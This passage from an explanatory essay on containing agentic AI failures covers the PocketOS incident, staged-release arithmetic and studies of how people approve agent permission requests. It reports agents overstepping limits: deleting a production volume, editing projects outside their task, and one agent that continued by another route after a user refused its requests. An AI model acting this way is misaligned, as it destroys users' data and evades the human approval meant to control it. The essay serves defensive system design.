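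Keeping the release small made it easier to stop, but not all of its effects could be undone. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. No harm came of this, but the model could have published confidential data the same way. A limited release also protects outsiders only if the limits hold. OpenAI posted its account on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face.

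### Harm that cannot be undone, and people who never agreed

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes a mathematical case against relying on recovery. Nagaraj and Lee, US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, calculate an agent's expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its blast radius (how much one failure can reach). Suppose an agent wrongly deletes records in one run out of 10,000, at a cost of $2,000 for each customer affected. If each failure reaches 50 customers, the expected harm is $10 per run. If the agent can reach only one customer's records at a time, the expected harm falls to $0.20 per run, even though the agent fails just as often.

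Nagaraj and Lee prove that when harm is irreversible, detecting it and trying to reverse it cannot replace prevention. The proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action in time. That was true at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, but it may not be true if a person has to approve the action first. Their numbers are illustrative and don't show how often such harm occurs. They also show that adding agents does not spread the risk if they all use the same model, because one fault can affect them all.

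A second objection concerns who bears the risk. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) treats introducing a new technology as an experiment on society and applies the ethics of experiments on people, including respect for autonomy and justice. By that standard, a company has to ask whether the people at risk agreed to it and whether they share in the benefits. The people who came to collect rental cars from PocketOS's customers had not agreed to the risk. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by late September 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 outside organisations that its agents might have affected them.

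Marcus (2026) concludes in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* that companies should withdraw these agents until they can fix them, as they would a car with defective brakes. Withdrawal would protect outsiders, but it would also remove useful agents and the chance to learn from their use. The comparison to a defective car is much stronger for an agent with broad internet access than for one that can only draft replies.

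OpenAI accepts part of the objection. It says a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits, in which case it might release the model only to trusted users or in constrained environments. In September, it warned that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

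Learning from failures in use is easiest to defend when the failures are small, reversible, and confined to people who accepted the risk. A team can design a system so that more failures meet these conditions.

### Which limits would have helped PocketOS

Five design choices limit what an agent can damage. Least privilege, the first in the table, means giving a system only the access its task needs.

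| Design choice | How it works | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The token can add and remove web domains and do nothing else | Railway refuses the deletion |
| Separate credentials | No credential within the agent's reach in staging works in production | The agent cannot delete the production volume |
| Backups out of reach | Copies are in an account that the agent has no credentials for | The agent deletes the volume, but PocketOS restores a recent copy |
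| Reversible actions | The service keeps deleted data for 48 hours | PocketOS undoes the deletion the same day |
| Confirmation outside the model | The service holds the request until a person approves it through another channel | The deletion waits, and the person probably refuses |

Any of the five changes would have changed the outcome, but PocketOS could not have made all of them on its own. Railway offered no token limited to domain work, so PocketOS would have had to keep the broader token somewhere the agent could not read it.

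Reversible deletion would have helped in more situations than the other safeguards. The Railway customer who lost a database on 13 April deleted the wrong volume by mistake. Narrower access would not have prevented this, because the customer was entitled to delete volumes. A confirmation prompt might not have either, because the customer might have confirmed the wrong choice. A 48-hour delay before permanent deletion would have saved the data both in this case and in the incident with Cursor's agent, without making the agent less capable of doing its job.

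The delay has to be long enough for somebody to notice the problem. PocketOS noticed within minutes, but the silent failures that Paul and Nandy collected took an average of 4.2 days to detect, so a 48-hour delay would often end before anyone noticed a few missing records. The undo also has to cover everything the action affects. Railway found that it had to delay deleting backups as well as volumes.

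Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would not achieve this because an agent can look up the name and type it. A text message to a person's phone would be better. An email would work only if the agent cannot read the inbox.

Railway also offers a connection designed for agents. It has a fixed set of tools, the user chooses which projects an agent may reach, and no token stays on the disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and one with a command line can bypass the connection if it finds another token. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

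### Staged release in numbers

A team can also limit damage by releasing an agent to a small share of its traffic first. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 runs a day at full release and fails in one in 10,000. A full release would cause about 10 failures a day, while a release to 1% of traffic would cause about one every 10 days. At 1%, the team would still have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within 30 days (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰).

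The last column below assumes that the team takes 4.2 days to notice the first failure and then stops the release. The average total is the first failure plus those that occur during the 4.2 days.

| Share of traffic | Failures per day | Average wait for the first failure | Time until a 95% chance of at least one | Average failures before the team stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 2.4 hours | 7 hours | 43 |
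| 10% | 1 | 1 day | 3 days | 5.2 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 days | 30 days | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 100 days | 300 days | 1.04 |

Releasing to a smaller share of traffic reduces the number of failures that follow the first one before anyone notices. It does not prevent the first failure, because the failure takes the same number of runs to appear whatever the share. Staging a release this way is most useful against silent failures. If the failure were a crash that the team noticed and stopped within 12 minutes, even a full release would average only about 1.1 failures.

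Reducing the new version's share of traffic from 10% to 1% prevents about four failures in this example, but raises the average wait for the first one from one day to ten. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure and the delay would each cause. If the new version also fixes a fault that affects one run in 1,000, keeping 99% of traffic on the old version for 30 days allows nearly 3,000 of the old failures, which would be a good reason to expand faster.

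Even after a month with 30,000 runs and no failures, the rule of three implies that the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 10,000, which would mean 10 failures a day after full release. If the team's monitoring detects only half of all failures, it needs 60 days without a detected failure to establish the same limit.

The choice of users for a trial also matters. A random 1% of traffic gives the best estimate of what will happen later, but those users may not know they are in a trial. Volunteers have accepted the risk, but they may use the agent differently from everyone else. A company could start with volunteers and move to a random sample once it has found the worst faults.

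Staging alone is a poor way to discover irreversible harm, because the team learns of the failure only when somebody suffers it. In the example, there is a 95% chance that somebody is harmed during a month at 1%. A team can instead let the agent request irreversible actions during the trial and have a person carry them out. If the person catches a bad request, the team can learn from the near miss.

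### What the limits cost

The IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed mostly reduced risk by making their agents less free to act. Fifteen of the 35 set some of the agent's actions or responses in advance, and one replaced an adaptive agent with a predefined workflow. Eight restricted the agent's tools, seven required a person to approve or revise its actions, and five gave it narrower goals.

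Twelve developers told Lee and colleagues about a trade-off with performance. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Six said that the extra checks also took time or money. The study did not measure how much usefulness the agents lost or how many failures the limits prevented, so a team cannot use it to decide how strict its limits should be.

Some controls leave the agent more freedom. Fourteen developers checked their agents' work, often with another model, but 17 worried that controls built on language models were inconsistent. A permission check in ordinary code avoids that problem. Some teams designed the agent's actions so that people could undo them, though two developers said this isn't always possible. When it is, a team should probably try it before taking tools away.

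### How people decide on permission requests

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions protects a system only if the person considers the request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

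People said they were more cautious about dangerous actions. Over three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. For deletion, 69.2% said they were less likely to give permission, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. These volunteers were describing their own habits, so they may be less careful in practice.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure does not prove carelessness. They summarise a more worrying experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The written rules blocked the least overreach. People had set most of their rules to "ask", then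 approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

A system could ask for approval less often and explain each request more fully. In Anthropic's large sample of tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so asking only about those would reduce 1,000 requests to about eight. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request show whether the user can undo the action and how. At PocketOS, a useful request would have shown that the volume was in production, that the command would also delete the attached backups, and that it would take effect immediately.

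An agent's permissions can also allow actions its user doesn't want. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent stopped asking and continued by a different route. Salerno and colleagues therefore want users to be able to reject an entire approach as well as a single action. Ordinary code can easily block access to one file, but deciding whether a new route serves a forbidden purpose requires judgment.

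### Why these limits still need design-stage analysis

Somebody has to decide which actions are irreversible before a system can ask about them. Partnership on AI lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and actions through another company's service as only sometimes reversible. Railway's deletion command was hard to judge because only the dashboard offered an undo. But according to the employee's reply to antjanlaban, the API documentation included a warning that deletion was permanent, so a team that checked each action in advance could have found out.

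Someone also has to decide which boundaries matter and look for anything that spans them, such as PocketOS's token or OpenAI's shared package server. STPA helps because it starts with unacceptable losses, which a team can often list even when it cannot foresee every way an agent might cause them.

If the analysis shows that a limit is missing, as Railway's 48-hour delay was, the team needs to assign someone to add it by a set date, just as it would for any other known fault.

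The shop with the refund agent could go through the agent's tools one at a time. Staff can correct order notes at any time, so the agent can write them freely. Nobody can recall an email once the customer has read it, so any email that promises money should wait for approval. Refunds are hard to recover after the payment company sends them, so the shop could hold each one for an hour to give staff time to cancel it. Before launch, the shop should test cancelling a held refund in a copy of the system, because the cancellation may not work.
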